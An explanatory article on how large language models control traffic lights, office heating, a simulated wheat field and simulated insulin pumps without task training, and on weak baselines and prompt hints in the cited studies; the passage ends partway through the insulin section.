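# Zero-shot decision-making by large language models from domain knowledge, and what it shows about their reasoning

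## How a language model can control a system without training on it

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Much of that text is about how to run things, such as when to water a crop, how to correct a high blood sugar reading, or which queue at a junction to release first. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to use this knowledge directly. They describe a task to a general-purpose model in words, list the available actions, and carry out the one the model names. This is called zero-shot when the model has not been trained on the task and its prompt (the text it receives) contains no worked examples of it.

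Language models have sometimes matched controllers that engineers built or trained for a single task, without being trained on that task themselves. A model may do this by applying a rule it recalls from existing writing, or by working out from the description of the system what each action would lead to. Both methods can produce the same actions, so success alone does not show which one the model used.

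### Control tasks and policies

In a control task, an agent repeatedly observes a system and chooses actions that affect it. The state is the full condition of the system at one moment. At a road junction, this is the position and speed of every vehicle and the colour of every light. The agent rarely has all of this information. It receives an observation, perhaps the number of cars standing in each lane, and picks an action from an allowed set, such as which lanes get a green light for the next thirty seconds. A reward is a number that measures how well things are going. The policy is the rule, program or model that turns observations into actions.

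Control differs from answering separate questions because each action affects later observations. A traffic light that always favours the busiest road can leave a single car on a side road waiting for many minutes, and a queue that looks harmless can later block the next junction.

Reinforcement learning (RL) produces a policy by trial and error. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonLight*, set out a typical version for traffic. Their trained controller observes a grid of numbers, with flow, lane occupancy and signal status for each movement through the junction. Its actions are the signal phases, meaning sets of movements that can have green together without colliding. The reward at time *t* is

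r_t = −(1/|V_t|) Σ w_t^v,

where V_t is the set of vehicles at the junction and w_t^v is the time that vehicle *v* has waited so far. Three cars that have waited 10, 20 and 60 seconds therefore give a reward of −30. The training algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which many studies use for comparison. PPO runs the current policy in a simulator, estimates whether each action turned out better than expected, and makes the better actions more probable, with a limit on how far one update can push the policy. Names play no part in any of this. An engineer could relabel every column of the grid at random, and training would produce an equally good controller.

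*Large Language Models as Traffic Signal Control Agents* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) writes a prompted policy as LLM(Prompt(O, A, D)), where O is the observation, A is the set of allowed actions and D is a description of the task. The formula contains no reward, and the model's weights, the numbers fixed by its original training, do not change. The names matter a great deal here because words like "queue" and "green light" connect the observation to what the model learned about traffic. That knowledge gives the model a prior, which is an expectation about what will work before it has seen any evidence from the task.

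### Plausible plans that would not run

In an early test of the idea, the models planned without observing their environment. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and Codex, for step-by-step plans for 88 household tasks such as making breakfast. Ten human judges decided whether each plan would accomplish its task, and the researchers checked whether it could run in a simulated home called VirtualHome. The judges accepted 77.86% of the plans from the largest GPT-3, compared with 70.05% of plans that people had written in a restrictive graphical editor, but only 7.79% of the GPT-3 plans could run. The judges accepted 64.87% of the Codex plans, and 18.07% could run.

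The plans were usually sensible ways to do the task, but they often failed over small details of what the simulator allowed. A model would write "open TV" when the simulator only recognised switching it on, or pack several movements into one step. Huang and colleagues then added software that replaced each step with whichever of 47,522 permitted steps was closest in meaning, and gave the model the corrected step before it wrote the next one. The software also chose a more relevant example for the prompt. The share of GPT-3's plans that could run rose to 73.05%, but the share that the judges accepted fell to 66.13%.

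Despite the title, the prompt always contained one worked example, a household task with its plan, so the test was not zero-shot under the stricter definition. Smaller models often just repeated the example, and because it was a valid plan, their output ran more often than GPT-3's.

### One decision at a traffic junction

Lai and colleagues closed the loop that the household planners had left open. Their system, LLMLight, gives a language model fresh traffic counts before every change of the lights. The junction has four approach roads, each with one lane for going straight on and one for turning left; right turns are always free. There are four phases, and each green lasts thirty seconds. In the example that Lai and colleagues print in full, the counts are these:

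| Phase | Lanes that get green | Cars queuing | Cars approaching (near, middle, far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETWT | East and west, straight on | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0, 2, 3 |
| NTST | North and south, straight on | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1, 1, 5 |
| ELWL | East and west, left turn | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| NLSL | North and south, left turn | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0, 0, 3 |

Software turns each row into a few lines of text. For the last phase, the prompt reads "Early queued: 4 (North), 3 (South), 7 (Total)", followed by similar lines for the approaching cars. The prompt then has a question about which signal would most improve traffic during the next phase. It also includes advice that congestion depends mainly on the queued cars, that distant cars are not urgent, and that "You MUST pay the MOST attention to lanes with long queue lengths". The model has to write an analysis, called a reasoning trace, before naming its choice.

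The published trace for these counts comes from LightGPT, a Llama 2 model that Lai and colleagues fine-tuned on traffic decisions. It lists the totals and selects NLSL because that phase has the most queued cars. Models without this fine-tuning did worse on the same counts. Two sizes of Llama 2 chose NTST; the smaller one's explanation was based on the large number of approaching cars, which the prompt had just described as less important. ChatGPT-3.5 chose ELWL, with the explanation that the phase with the fewest vehicles would help most. This would have given thirty seconds of green to two lanes with no queue and a single car still far off. Lai and colleagues give no answer for this case from GPT-4, their strongest model without the fine-tuning.

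The simplest rule available, serving the longest queue, makes the same choice as LightGPT here. The queues are 5, 2, 0 and 7, and the rule picks NLSL, which has the queue of 7. The rule also matches LightGPT's choices in two further cases that Lai and colleagues showed to traffic police and experienced drivers. LightGPT chose NTST when nine cars were queuing for it and at most six for any other phase, and ELWL when ten were queuing for it and at most six for any other. The experts approved of LightGPT's reasoning, which was sound, but its central premise was already in the prompt.

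Someone who knew no rule could still choose NLSL by predicting how long cars would wait under each option. Fourteen cars are queuing. Suppose that thirty seconds of green clears every queued car in the lanes it serves and that no new cars arrive. Green for NLSL leaves seven cars standing, which adds up to 7 × 30 = 210 car-seconds of waiting. The total would be 270 for ETWT, 360 for NTST and 420 for ELWL. Under these assumptions, the forecast and the rule always lead to the same choice, because releasing the most cars leaves the fewest behind. A model's choices at junctions like this one therefore can't show which procedure it follows, however many junctions are tested.

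Applying a familiar rule and reasoning about the task lead to different decisions only where the rule gives a bad answer or the model cannot recognise which rule applies. Obfuscation tests create the second situation by replacing meaningful names with arbitrary ones while keeping the task's structure the same. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether applying a recalled rule to new numbers counts as reasoning.

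### How the untrained models scored

Lai and colleagues simulated an hour of traffic at twelve junctions in Jinan, China, and compared controllers by average travel time. Trips averaged 597.62 seconds when the lights changed at random and 481.79 seconds when they followed a fixed timetable. MaxPressure, a standard rule from 2013, reduced the average to 281.58 seconds. It serves the phase with the greatest "pressure", which is the number of cars waiting to enter the junction minus the number already waiting on the roads beyond it. The best RL controller, which shares information between neighbouring junctions, reached 274.67 seconds, and GPT-4, without training on the system, reached 275.26 seconds.

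That was a striking result in 2023, but it did not hold for language models in general. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 536.79, worse than the timetable, and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) scored 1,115.97, far worse than random switching. GPT-4 also did not always match the best trained controller. On one Hangzhou dataset, it took 318.71 seconds, compared with 304.47 for the controller.

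The first version of the paper gives a partial measure of how much GPT-4's result depended on the advice about queues. Lai and colleagues had GPT-4 write its policy as a short Python function, once from a bare description of the task and once with a hint to give priority to queued and nearby cars. Without the hint, travel times were longer than with MaxPressure on all five datasets, though on two of them by less than a second. With the hint, they were shorter on all five. On the Hangzhou dataset where it helped most, the hint cut travel time from 337.85 to 313.68 seconds. Even without the hint, GPT-4's controller stayed within 4% of MaxPressure, which means that GPT-4 already had a good deal of usable knowledge about traffic.

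That study lacks a comparison with a controller that simply serves the longest queue. MaxPressure is closely related to this rule. The two are identical at a single junction whose exit roads never fill up, as *Leveraging Queue Length and Attention Mechanisms for Enhanced Traffic Signal Control Optimization* (2022) explains, but they can differ in a network.

In *When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) did include the longest-queue rule, and they tested current fast, cheap models. The models received queue lengths, longest waits and the time since each phase last had green, and had to return a choice without explanation. The table gives average waiting time in seconds over three half-hour simulated runs.

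| Controller | One junction | One junction, Cologne map | Grid of four | Three junctions, Cologne map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timetable | 19.40 | 8.98 | 8.34 | 6.24 |
| MaxPressure | 6.00 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Longest queue | 6.03 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 53.55 |
| PPO | 4.16 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 1.64 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.32 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 37.26 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.88 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
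| GPT-6 Luna | 3.76 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.20 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.25 |

At the first junction, all four language models beat the trained PPO controller and the rules, including the longest-queue rule by a wide margin, so they cannot have been following that rule alone. They may have balanced queue length against waiting time, which is also a simple rule, but Zhang and colleagues did not run it as a controller. The waiting times also somewhat overstate DeepSeek's performance, because it let 351 vehicles an hour through this junction, against 401 for PPO.

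On the other three layouts, GLM equalled or narrowly beat the best conventional controller, while the remaining models usually trailed one of the simple rules. DeepSeek and the longest-queue rule both produced severe jams in some runs on the three-junction map. In a small additional experiment at the first junction, Zhang and colleagues had the models reason more before answering. All four models had their lowest waiting times at the lowest reasoning setting.

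### Where the knowledge sits

The domain knowledge used in a decision, meaning facts and rules of thumb about a field, can come from three places. The model may have learned it during training and stored it in its weights. The prompt may include it, like the advice about long queues. It may also be built into the scaffold, the software around the model that formats observations, stores notes and checks or limits actions.

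The scaffold is the easiest of these to overlook. Zhang and colleagues measured its effect on Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of options and returns probabilities without writing any text. When Jev received a plain list of lanes with their queues, cars at the first junction waited 296.70 seconds on average, about fifteen times as long as under the fixed timetable. Waiting fell to 3.65 seconds when Zhang and colleagues regrouped the same traffic data by signal phase and added the time since each phase was last green. Jev no longer had to work out which lanes each phase would release, because an engineer had already done so. OpenAI's comparable decision model improved from 409.07 to 4.37 seconds. LLMLight's prompt already uses the same grouping and includes totals.

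A scaffold can also override bad decisions. In ReasonLight, a language model only revises the choices of a trained RL controller, and if it picks an unavailable phase, the software uses the controller's original choice. Even studies that try to exclude prior knowledge supply some. In *Towards Zero-Knowledge Task Planning via a Language-based Approach*, Merz Hoffmeister, Scassellati and Rakita (2026) forbid maps, object locations, past experience of the task and fine-tuning. Their household robot still receives a list of possible actions, the classes of object it can handle, general conditions such as whether something is open, and a reminder that it can hold only one thing at a time. They justify supplying this information because it stays the same across tasks, which is reasonable, but "zero knowledge" then means no knowledge of the particular task.

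### How much feedback the model gets

Studies labeled zero-shot also differ in what feedback the model receives about the results of its actions. The household planners of 2022 received no feedback after writing a plan.

Other systems get feedback within an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. LLMLight's model receives new counts before each decision, so a poor choice leads to a longer queue in the next prompt, although the prompt doesn't include the model's earlier choices. Merz Hoffmeister and colleagues give their model more explicit feedback. When their robot reaches for something that is too far away, out of view or nonexistent, the software sends the model the failed plan and an error message, and the model repairs the plan and tries again.

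A system can use feedback from one run in later runs without changing the model's weights. Wei, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Virtual Traffic Police*, use a language model to adjust the settings of an ordinary traffic signal controller after accidents and roadworks. The model consults a database built from past incident reports. The system then uses the model again to check the output and add new entries to the database, so it has more material to use for later incidents.

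### Four checks on a zero-shot result

Contamination is the presence of a test task, or its solution, in the model's training data. In an exam, it lets a model repeat a memorised answer. Memorisation helps less in a control task, because the observations depend on the agent's own earlier actions and a memorised list of moves soon stops fitting them. But a model could still use a memorised strategy. Lai and colleagues used public traffic datasets, and MaxPressure had been in print for a decade. One cannot tell from a good score whether a model used ordinary domain knowledge, such as the fact that long queues matter, or had read a finished controller for the same simulator, which would be contamination.

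Hints in the prompt are easier to detect. A reader can compare the instructions with the model's behaviour to see whether the instructions already amount to a policy. The better test is to delete the hint and rerun the experiment, as Lai and colleagues did with GPT-4.

A language model that is given its scores from earlier runs and revises its approach is learning by trial and error through text, even if its weights don't change. Its score after twenty runs should therefore be compared with another method's score after twenty runs, and only its first run shows what it could do from prior knowledge. By comparison, the PPO controller for the single junctions in Zhang and colleagues' study trained for 100,000 steps, equivalent to almost six days of continuous simulated traffic.

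The last check is whether the baseline, the controller that researchers compare the language model with, is strong enough. A weak baseline can make almost any model look capable. *OracleTSC* (2026) reports two versions of the same fixed timetable at one simulated junction. The average travel time was 923.67 seconds with the timing parameter at 10 and 552.72 seconds with it at 30. MaxPressure averaged 303.81 seconds there and a trained RL controller 116.64, so a model that halved the first figure would still be far behind both. Trained baselines can be weak too. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO for only 30,000 steps on their three-junction map, fewer than on the single junctions, and it lost to MaxPressure on that map. A review from August 2026, *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems*, found no evidence that language-model agents control signals better than specialist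 methods. It named optimisation, MaxPressure and RL with several cooperating agents as the baselines to beat.

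## Heating a building and growing a wheat crop

Buildings and crops respond slowly. A large office can take hours to warm up, and a farmer harvests wheat months after fertilising it, so a language model that needs a few seconds to answer is fast enough to manage either. Both also have good textbook rules. A room needs more heat the further it is below its target temperature, and a crop needs whichever nutrient the soil is short of. These rules use the latest measurements, so they often work in buildings and fields that the model hasn't managed before. Good results at a new site therefore don't show that the model has worked out anything about that site.

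### GPT-4 in a simulated office

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-Trained Large Language Models for Industrial Control*, tested GPT-4 on heating, ventilation and air conditioning, known as HVAC. Their main test simulated ten days in a medium-sized office in International Falls, Minnesota, with one decision an hour. The controller received the temperature of each room, the outdoor and ground temperatures, the sunlight and the heat output of the occupants. It then chose a number between −1 and 1 for each room. Negative numbers meant cooling, positive numbers meant heating, and the size of the number set how far the valve opened. The reward has one term for saving energy and another for comfort:

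r = (1 − Σ|a_i| / n) + α(1 − Σ(t_i − T)² / (nT))

Here *n* is the number of rooms, a_i the action for room *i*, t_i its temperature, T the target of 22 °C, and α the weight on comfort. Suppose four rooms are at 21, 20, 23 and 19 °C. The squared errors add to 15, so the comfort term is 1 − 15/88 = 0.83. If the valves are 95, 90, 72 and 68% open, the energy term is 0.19, and with α = 1 the reward is 1.02.

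Software assembled a new prompt at every step. Its task description gave GPT-4 the role of HVAC administrator for a certain type of building in a certain city and climate. Guidelines then specified the answer format and gave two rules for the current season. In winter, the rules were to set a room's action higher the further the room was below the target temperature, and lower the further it was above. This is proportional control, which is already a usable policy.

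The prompt also contained demonstrations: earlier situations with the actions taken and their results. The standard version had eight. Two were the latest steps of GPT-4's own run, and two were typical cases from a library of PPO runs. To find the other four, the software converted the description of the current state into a list of numbers representing its meaning and retrieved the closest matches from the same library. A fixed program added comments to each demonstration on which rooms had ended up too warm or too cold and which way the actions for those rooms should change.

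The prompt ended with the current temperatures, rounded to whole degrees. GPT-4 answered with a list of whole numbers such as [95, 90, 72, 68], which the software converted back into valve positions. The simulator then advanced one hour, and the process repeated.

With these demonstrations, the standard version was not strictly zero-shot, but Song and colleagues also ran versions without them.

### What each part of the prompt contributed

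GPT-4's mean reward over five runs ranged from 1.09 to 1.23, depending on the demonstrations it received. PPO reached 1.21 after 100 million training steps, or more than 11,000 years of hourly decisions. The best score, 1.35, came from model predictive control (MPC), which forecasts the results of possible actions and picks the best sequence. Song and colleagues gave MPC the true outdoor temperatures for the next ten steps, so they treated its score as an upper limit. Random actions scored −26.72.

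The table shows how GPT-4's score changed with the prompt.

| Prompt | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Four of GPT-4's own latest steps as the only demonstrations | 1.23 |
| Standard eight demonstrations, with the PPO ones from other offices and climates | 1.16 |
| Standard, without rounding the numbers | 1.07 |
| Standard, without comments on the demonstrations | 0.99 |
| Standard, with GPT-4 writing the comments itself | 0.59 |
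| Four retrieved PPO demonstrations only | 0.86 |
| Two retrieved PPO demonstrations only | 0.51 |
| No demonstrations, task description only | 1.12 |
| No demonstrations, description and control rules | 1.07 |
| No demonstrations, control rules only | 1.04 |
| No demonstrations, description or control rules | 1.01 |

In the strictly zero-shot test, GPT-4 scored 1.12 with only a task description and the current state. The prompt contained no control rule and no record of earlier steps, so GPT-4 must have supplied the rule itself. Adding the written rules lowered the score by 0.05, a small difference for five runs.

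Examples from trained controllers made GPT-4 perform worse when it had no other information. Song and colleagues explain that a good action in one building may be a bad one in another, which is plausible because their PPO controllers did behave differently from building to building. But differences between buildings can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4's lowest score with the full set of eight, 1.09, came when the PPO examples were from the same building and climate as the test.

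The comments mattered more. Without them, the standard version's score fell from 1.16 to 0.99, and when GPT-4 had to judge the demonstrations itself, the score fell to 0.59. Song and colleagues suspect that their instruction for judging the demonstrations was too simple. But the program that wrote the comments did part of the controller's work, because it compared each room's temperature with the target and stated the direction of the correction.

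Song and colleagues did not test a thermostat program that follows the two written rules. Such a program would take a few lines of code and be a far stronger baseline than random actions, which almost any sensible rule would beat.

Song and colleagues also added random noise to the outdoor temperature. PPO's reward dropped from 1.21 to 1.07, while GPT-4's barely changed, from 1.16 to 1.15. They present this as robustness. It is a real advantage, and also what one would expect if the controller responds mainly to how far each room is from 22 °C.

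### A winter trial in Yokohama

Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Office-in-the-Loop*, tested the idea in a rented 322-square-metre office in Yokohama, Japan. The office had seven heating and cooling units and about 19 people on an average day, and the trial ran in two periods between 15 January and 8 March. Every two hours during the working day, GPT-4 received the indoor and outdoor temperatures, an estimate of power use, the workers' comfort ratings, and its earlier settings with their results. For each unit, it proposed either a temperature or switching it off. The researchers took the most frequent of ten answers, and people checked the settings and entered them by hand.

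Later papers often cite this trial for cutting energy use by 47.9% and discomfort by 26.3% (47.92% and 26.36% in the original). Average daily electricity use fell from 82.40 to 42.92 kilowatt-hours. Workers rated their comfort from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot), and the root mean square of these ratings, which measures their typical distance from zero, fell from 1.180 to 0.869. The second percentage is therefore a drop in how strongly workers felt hot or cold, not in the number who were uncomfortable.

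Sawada and colleagues used a regression to adjust for outdoor temperature and the number of people present. They estimated a reduction of 49.5 kilowatt-hours a day, more than the raw difference of 39.5, so the weather doesn't explain the saving.

The baseline is a bigger problem. It was the office's usual winter setting, a constant 23 °C in an automatic mode that started heating or cooling when the room was 1.5 °C off target for three minutes. GPT-4 mostly chose lower temperatures. On 7 March, it began with settings of 20 to 22 °C, and by the fourth decision of the day it had switched off four of the seven units and set the other three to 20 °C. Someone who set the thermostat to 20 °C in the morning and switched units off once the room was warm might have saved much of the same energy. Sawada and colleagues didn't test such a rule, so the trial shows that GPT-4 ran the office better than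 a fixed 23 °C setting did, but not how much of the gain required a language model.

More information also made the result worse. When a second model described a map of the office showing where people sat and which areas were warm, the energy saving fell to 34.97%, while comfort stayed almost the same. With the map, the system kept units on wherever people were present, even if they had given no feedback.

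In a later exercise with the same data, Sawada and colleagues gave the last prompt of 7 March to GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.0, and asked each for its settings and a mathematical justification. All three chose to leave four units off and set the others to 20 °C, but their formulas were quite different. GPT-4o put a weight of 0.6 on energy and 0.4 on comfort, on the grounds that saving energy mattered more, while Gemini put 0.7 on comfort and 0.3 on energy, on the grounds that comfort affected productivity. Sawada and colleagues regard these as rational explanations of a complex environment. A simpler explanation for the agreement is that the history in the prompt included GPT-4's settings from two hours earlier, which were identical. The models could have copied them and written the formulas afterwards, in which case the formulas would not show how the settings were chosen.

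### Newer building controllers

*ThermoLLM* (Bhatt, Lin and colleagues, 2026) returned to simulation with a newer OpenAI model, GPT Sol-6. The simulated office has five zones, each with its own heating and cooling setting. Every 15 minutes, the model receives the current readings, the last ten steps, and an extract from a graph of the building that records which sensor, thermostat and air supply belongs to which zone. It writes a 75-minute plan with a short justification for each zone. The software applies only the first 15 minutes of each plan before the model writes a new one.

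Bhatt and colleagues compared five controllers during one summer week and one winter week in each of Chicago, New York and Arizona. They measured comfort with the predicted mean vote, a standard formula that estimates how warm or cold people would feel. In Chicago in January, the estimate fell outside the acceptable range in 5.39% of samples taken while the building was occupied under ThermoLLM, 31.38% under PPO and 61.95% under a fixed seasonal rule. The figure for DARLIN, an earlier language-model controller that looks up advice in 5,092 research papers, was 12.87%. ThermoLLM came first in all six weeks on a score that gave energy and comfort equal weight.

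This evidence is stronger than Song and colleagues' because the trained rivals were more varied and PPO was trained separately for each place and season. ThermoLLM used less energy than PPO and kept the building more comfortable in five of the six weeks. The results were also repeatable where Bhatt and colleagues checked. In five runs of the Arizona summer week, energy use averaged 304.80 kilowatt-hours with a standard deviation of 0.27.

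The fixed rule was again weak. In winter it kept every zone between 20 and 23.5 °C. In Chicago this left the average vote almost at the cold limit, and the rule came last on both energy and comfort. An obvious improvement would be to warm occupied zones a little more and let empty ones cool down, but Bhatt and colleagues did not include such a rule.

Bhatt and colleagues credit ThermoLLM's lead over DARLIN to the building graph, but they report no run of ThermoLLM without the graph, and DARLIN differs in other ways, including an extra model call to summarise the research papers. They set the model's reasoning effort to "none", so it achieved its results without a long chain of reasoning before the answer. The result can't be due to the safety software, which replaced fewer than one in a thousand of the model's decisions.

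Other systems leave the physical control to trained policies. In *Large Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control*, Demirel, Fernengel and colleagues had a language model choose every five minutes among the actions proposed by four RL controllers. The mean reward was up to 5.1% higher than with the best single controller, though the researchers had not tuned the controllers individually. The prompt listed the immediate reward each proposed action would earn, so the model could choose sensibly without knowing anything about heat pumps.

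There is still little evidence from real buildings. In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies indexed by March 2026. They rated none as ready for use now, three as near-term and 63 as research only. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 used only simulation. Two of the three near-term studies report the same Yokohama trial, which was the only test of control in a real building.

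Neubauer and colleagues recommend language models mainly for work with documents, sensor names and operators' questions. They regard MPC and RL as better defaults for control itself, though they note that those methods have seldom run real buildings either. One chiller control system took about two seconds per decision, which is fast enough for equipment that switches every few minutes but too slow for the fastest control loops. Neubauer and colleagues worry more about reliability than speed, because many studies report a single run and repeated runs can give different answers.

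### A season of wheat

Farming adds a longer delay between an action and its result. In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026) had a team of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, manage a simulated wheat field over a 241-day season. Each day the system received 15 readings on the weather, soil and crop and chose one of 17 actions. It could do nothing, apply 2, 4, 6 or 8 kilograms per hectare of nitrogen, phosphorus or potassium, or irrigate with 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 centimetres of water.

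The simulator was WOFOSTGym, which Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern (2025) built around an established model of crop growth so that researchers could train RL controllers on farming tasks.

Kaushik and colleagues divided each daily decision among several components:

1. Six "perception agents", which are ordinary programs, turn the readings into structured reports.
2. A Manager Agent combines the reports into a summary of the field.
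3. A Decision Agent picks an action and an amount.
4. A Revision Agent can change the amount, but not the type of action.
5. A safety guard, also an ordinary program, checks that the action is allowed, and another component carries it out.
6. A Reflection Agent compares the result with what the others expected and sends each of them advice for the next day.

Four of these components call the language model, which gives 4 × 241 = 964 calls per season. None of them had training on the task, but they received feedback during the season through the daily readings and the Reflection Agent's advice.

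Kaushik and colleagues compared the agents with a fixed schedule of fertiliser and water, a field left alone, and PPO. PPO had trained only in the original environment, which used South Dakota's weather from 2000. The second environment used 1984 weather from a site in Belgium and a different soil.

| Environment | Controller | Yield (kg/ha) | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Phosphorus (kg/ha) | Potassium (kg/ha) | Water (cm) |
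|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Language-model agents | 4,152 | 68 | 12 | 72 | 21 |
| Original | PPO | 5,976 | 554 | 142 | 258 | 141 |
| Changed | Language-model agents | 6,519 | 98 | 16 | 100 | 28.5 |
| Changed | PPO | 110 | 632 | 170 | 360 | 113 |
| Both | Fixed schedule | – | 30 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| Both | No intervention | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the original environment, the agents grew 69% as much wheat as PPO. After the change, PPO's crop almost completely failed, while the agents had a better harvest than before. In both environments, the agents used less than 28% as much of each input as PPO did. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that the agents adapt to a changed environment better than RL does.

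### Did the agents adapt?

PPO's failure to transfer is a poor measure of the agents' success, because a more broadly trained PPO controller might have transferred. This one trained for about a million steps, or roughly 4,150 seasons, all with the same weather, place and soil. One of its 15 readings is the number of days since the start, so it could do well by learning what to apply on each date, a schedule that would be useless in another climate. WOFOSTGym lets researchers prevent this by training on many weather years and several soils at once, but Kaushik and colleagues describe training in the original environment only. Solow and colleagues had also found that standard RL methods struggle with the long delays in farming.

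PPO's heavy use of fertiliser and water probably has a similar cause. WOFOSTGym rewards yield by default, and penalises the use of inputs only if the researcher adds a penalty. Kaushik and colleagues name limiting inputs as a secondary goal of the task, but they describe no such penalty in PPO's training, so PPO probably had little reason to use less. To apply the totals in the table, it must have fertilised or irrigated on at least 192 of the 241 days in the original environment.

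The two simplest policies, leaving the field untreated and following a fixed schedule, are more useful than PPO for judging the agents. If an untreated field at the second site yields nearly as much as the agents' fields, their management added little there, however badly PPO did. Kaushik and colleagues plot the yields of both policies, but compare the agents only with PPO in their discussion. The fixed schedule is also an uneven comparison, since it supplied less than half as much nitrogen as the agents and at most a tenth as much water. The agents could therefore have harvested more than the schedule just by applying more nitrogen and water, without timing them any better.

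The agents seem to have behaved in much the same way at both sites. At the second site, they used 44% more nitrogen, 33% more phosphorus, 39% more potassium and 36% more water, so the proportions hardly changed. A general rule of topping up whatever is low would produce this pattern if the second site ran short more often. The agents may still have timed their actions differently, which wouldn't appear in season totals.

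Kaushik and colleagues give one detailed example of adaptation. After an application of potassium, the reading for available potassium rose from 0.138 to 1.284. The Decision Agent then withheld potassium and applied a little nitrogen, which was running low. This was a sensible choice, but a program with a threshold for each nutrient would have made it too. The higher reading shows only that the fertiliser had reached the soil, and any benefit to the wheat would become clear much later. The agents had a single season, so they could not use one harvest to improve the next.

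Kaushik and colleagues report no run without the Reflection Agent, the Revision Agent or the structured reports, so we don't know how much each contributes. The reports may matter a good deal, as the regrouped data did in Zhang and colleagues' traffic study. PPO received the measurements as a plain list of numbers instead.

Kaushik and colleagues also report only one result for each controller in each environment, with no repeated runs or measure of spread. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and small differences can add up over 241 days. The results cover only one season in one changed environment, which is too little to tell how often the agents would do as well.

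The agents grew a reasonable crop at two sites without any practice seasons, and PPO needed thousands of simulated seasons to do better at one of them. General knowledge of farming would be enough to explain this. To show that the agents had learned something particular about the second site, Kaushik and colleagues would need to test them at a site where the usual advice fails, such as one where the standard response to a low soil reading harms the crop.

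## Dosing insulin for simulated patients

Insulin is a hormone that lowers the level of glucose, a sugar, in the blood. People with type 1 diabetes make too little of it, so they inject it or use a pump. The textbook response to high glucose is to give more insulin, but a dose from an hour ago is still lowering glucose, and adding another can push it dangerously low. If insulin is leaking out where the pump's tube enters the skin, larger doses don't fix the problem.

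A controller that doses insulin has to find out the relevant facts while it acts, whereas a medical exam question states them and is marked once. Each dose works for hours, so its effect overlaps with those of later meals, exercise and doses. Glucose sensor readings lag behind blood glucose and can be too high or too low. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) also lists quantities that have no sensor: the concentration of insulin in the blood, the absorption of sugar from the gut and its release by the liver. The paper's controllers were language models trained to imitate a reinforcement learning expert, so they were not zero-shot.

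### How DiabAgent makes a decision

*DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose language models can dose insulin without training on the task, using only simulated patients. It introduced a simulator called DiabetSim, a set of tasks called SweetBench, and a scaffold through which a model operates an insulin pump, choosing every action itself. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, 2026), a model instead wrote its glucose policy as code and refined it with feedback. The resulting policy beat PPO within the training budget.

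In the main test, a sensor sends a glucose reading every five minutes. At each decision, the model receives the recent readings, the state of the pump, any alarms and a log of earlier doses. The scaffold adds estimates of how much insulin is still acting and how much carbohydrate the body has yet to absorb. The prompt also contains the scoring rule, the pump's limits and the patient's prescribed treatment settings. Those settings can be wrong for the patient, because DiabetSim sets them separately from how the simulated body responds.

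The model estimates where glucose is heading, chooses one action and gives a reason. It can order a bolus (a single dose) or temporarily change the basal rate (the slow supply the pump delivers all day). It can also suspend the pump, replace the infusion set that carries insulin under the skin, check the sensor with a finger-prick test, give the patient fast-acting carbohydrate, or wait. The pump software rejects any command outside its limits and returns the reason.

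With each action, the model also sets the time of its next decision and which events should trigger one sooner, such as a new reading, a reported meal or an alarm. For the main test, Li and colleagues fixed the interval at one hour but allowed up to six extra decisions a day in response to events, for a maximum of 30.

The model also keeps a personal record of how this patient has responded to meals, activity and insulin. The conversation starts again each day, but the record remains until the task ends. The test is zero-shot and the model's weights never change, but the model gets a great deal of feedback while it treats the patient.

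### The 212 tasks

Li and colleagues adapted each of SweetBench's 32 scenarios to between four and eight simulated people, which produced 212 tasks of 72 hours each. The scenarios cover the timing and absorption of meals (28 tasks), insulin left over from earlier doses (28), exercise (24), changing insulin needs (38), pumps that deliver too little (28), sensor errors (36), and illness and recovery (30). In one scenario, a patient takes insulin for a meal, cancels the meal and then exercises. In another, insulin leaks out while the sensor's readings drift further above the true glucose level. Following the ordinary rule does harm in such situations, and the wheat study had none of them.

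Li and colleagues defined three levels of information:

- Under I2, the model receives only sensor and pump data, its own records and the estimates made from them. Nobody reports meals or other events.
- I1 adds the time and carbohydrate content of each meal.
- I0 also adds reports in ordinary language, such as plans for meals and descriptions of upcoming events.

The main comparison uses I2. It therefore leaves out the written reports, which a language model can read directly and a rule-based controller cannot.

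### The score

SweetBench uses a version of the Composite Continuous Glucose Monitoring Index, or COGI, which runs from 0 to 100:

COGI = 0.50 × S_TIR + 0.35 × S_Hypo + 0.15 × S_GV

S_TIR is the percentage of time that glucose is in the target range, here 4 to 8 mmol/L (about 72 to 144 mg/dL). The hypoglycemia subscore is S_Hypo = 100 × (1 − TBR/15), where TBR is the percentage of time below 70 mg/dL. It falls to zero when TBR is 15%. The variability subscore is S_GV = 100 × (108 − SD)/90, where SD is the standard deviation of glucose in mg/dL. S_GV is limited to values from 0 to 100. All three subscores use the true glucose level, which the model never receives.

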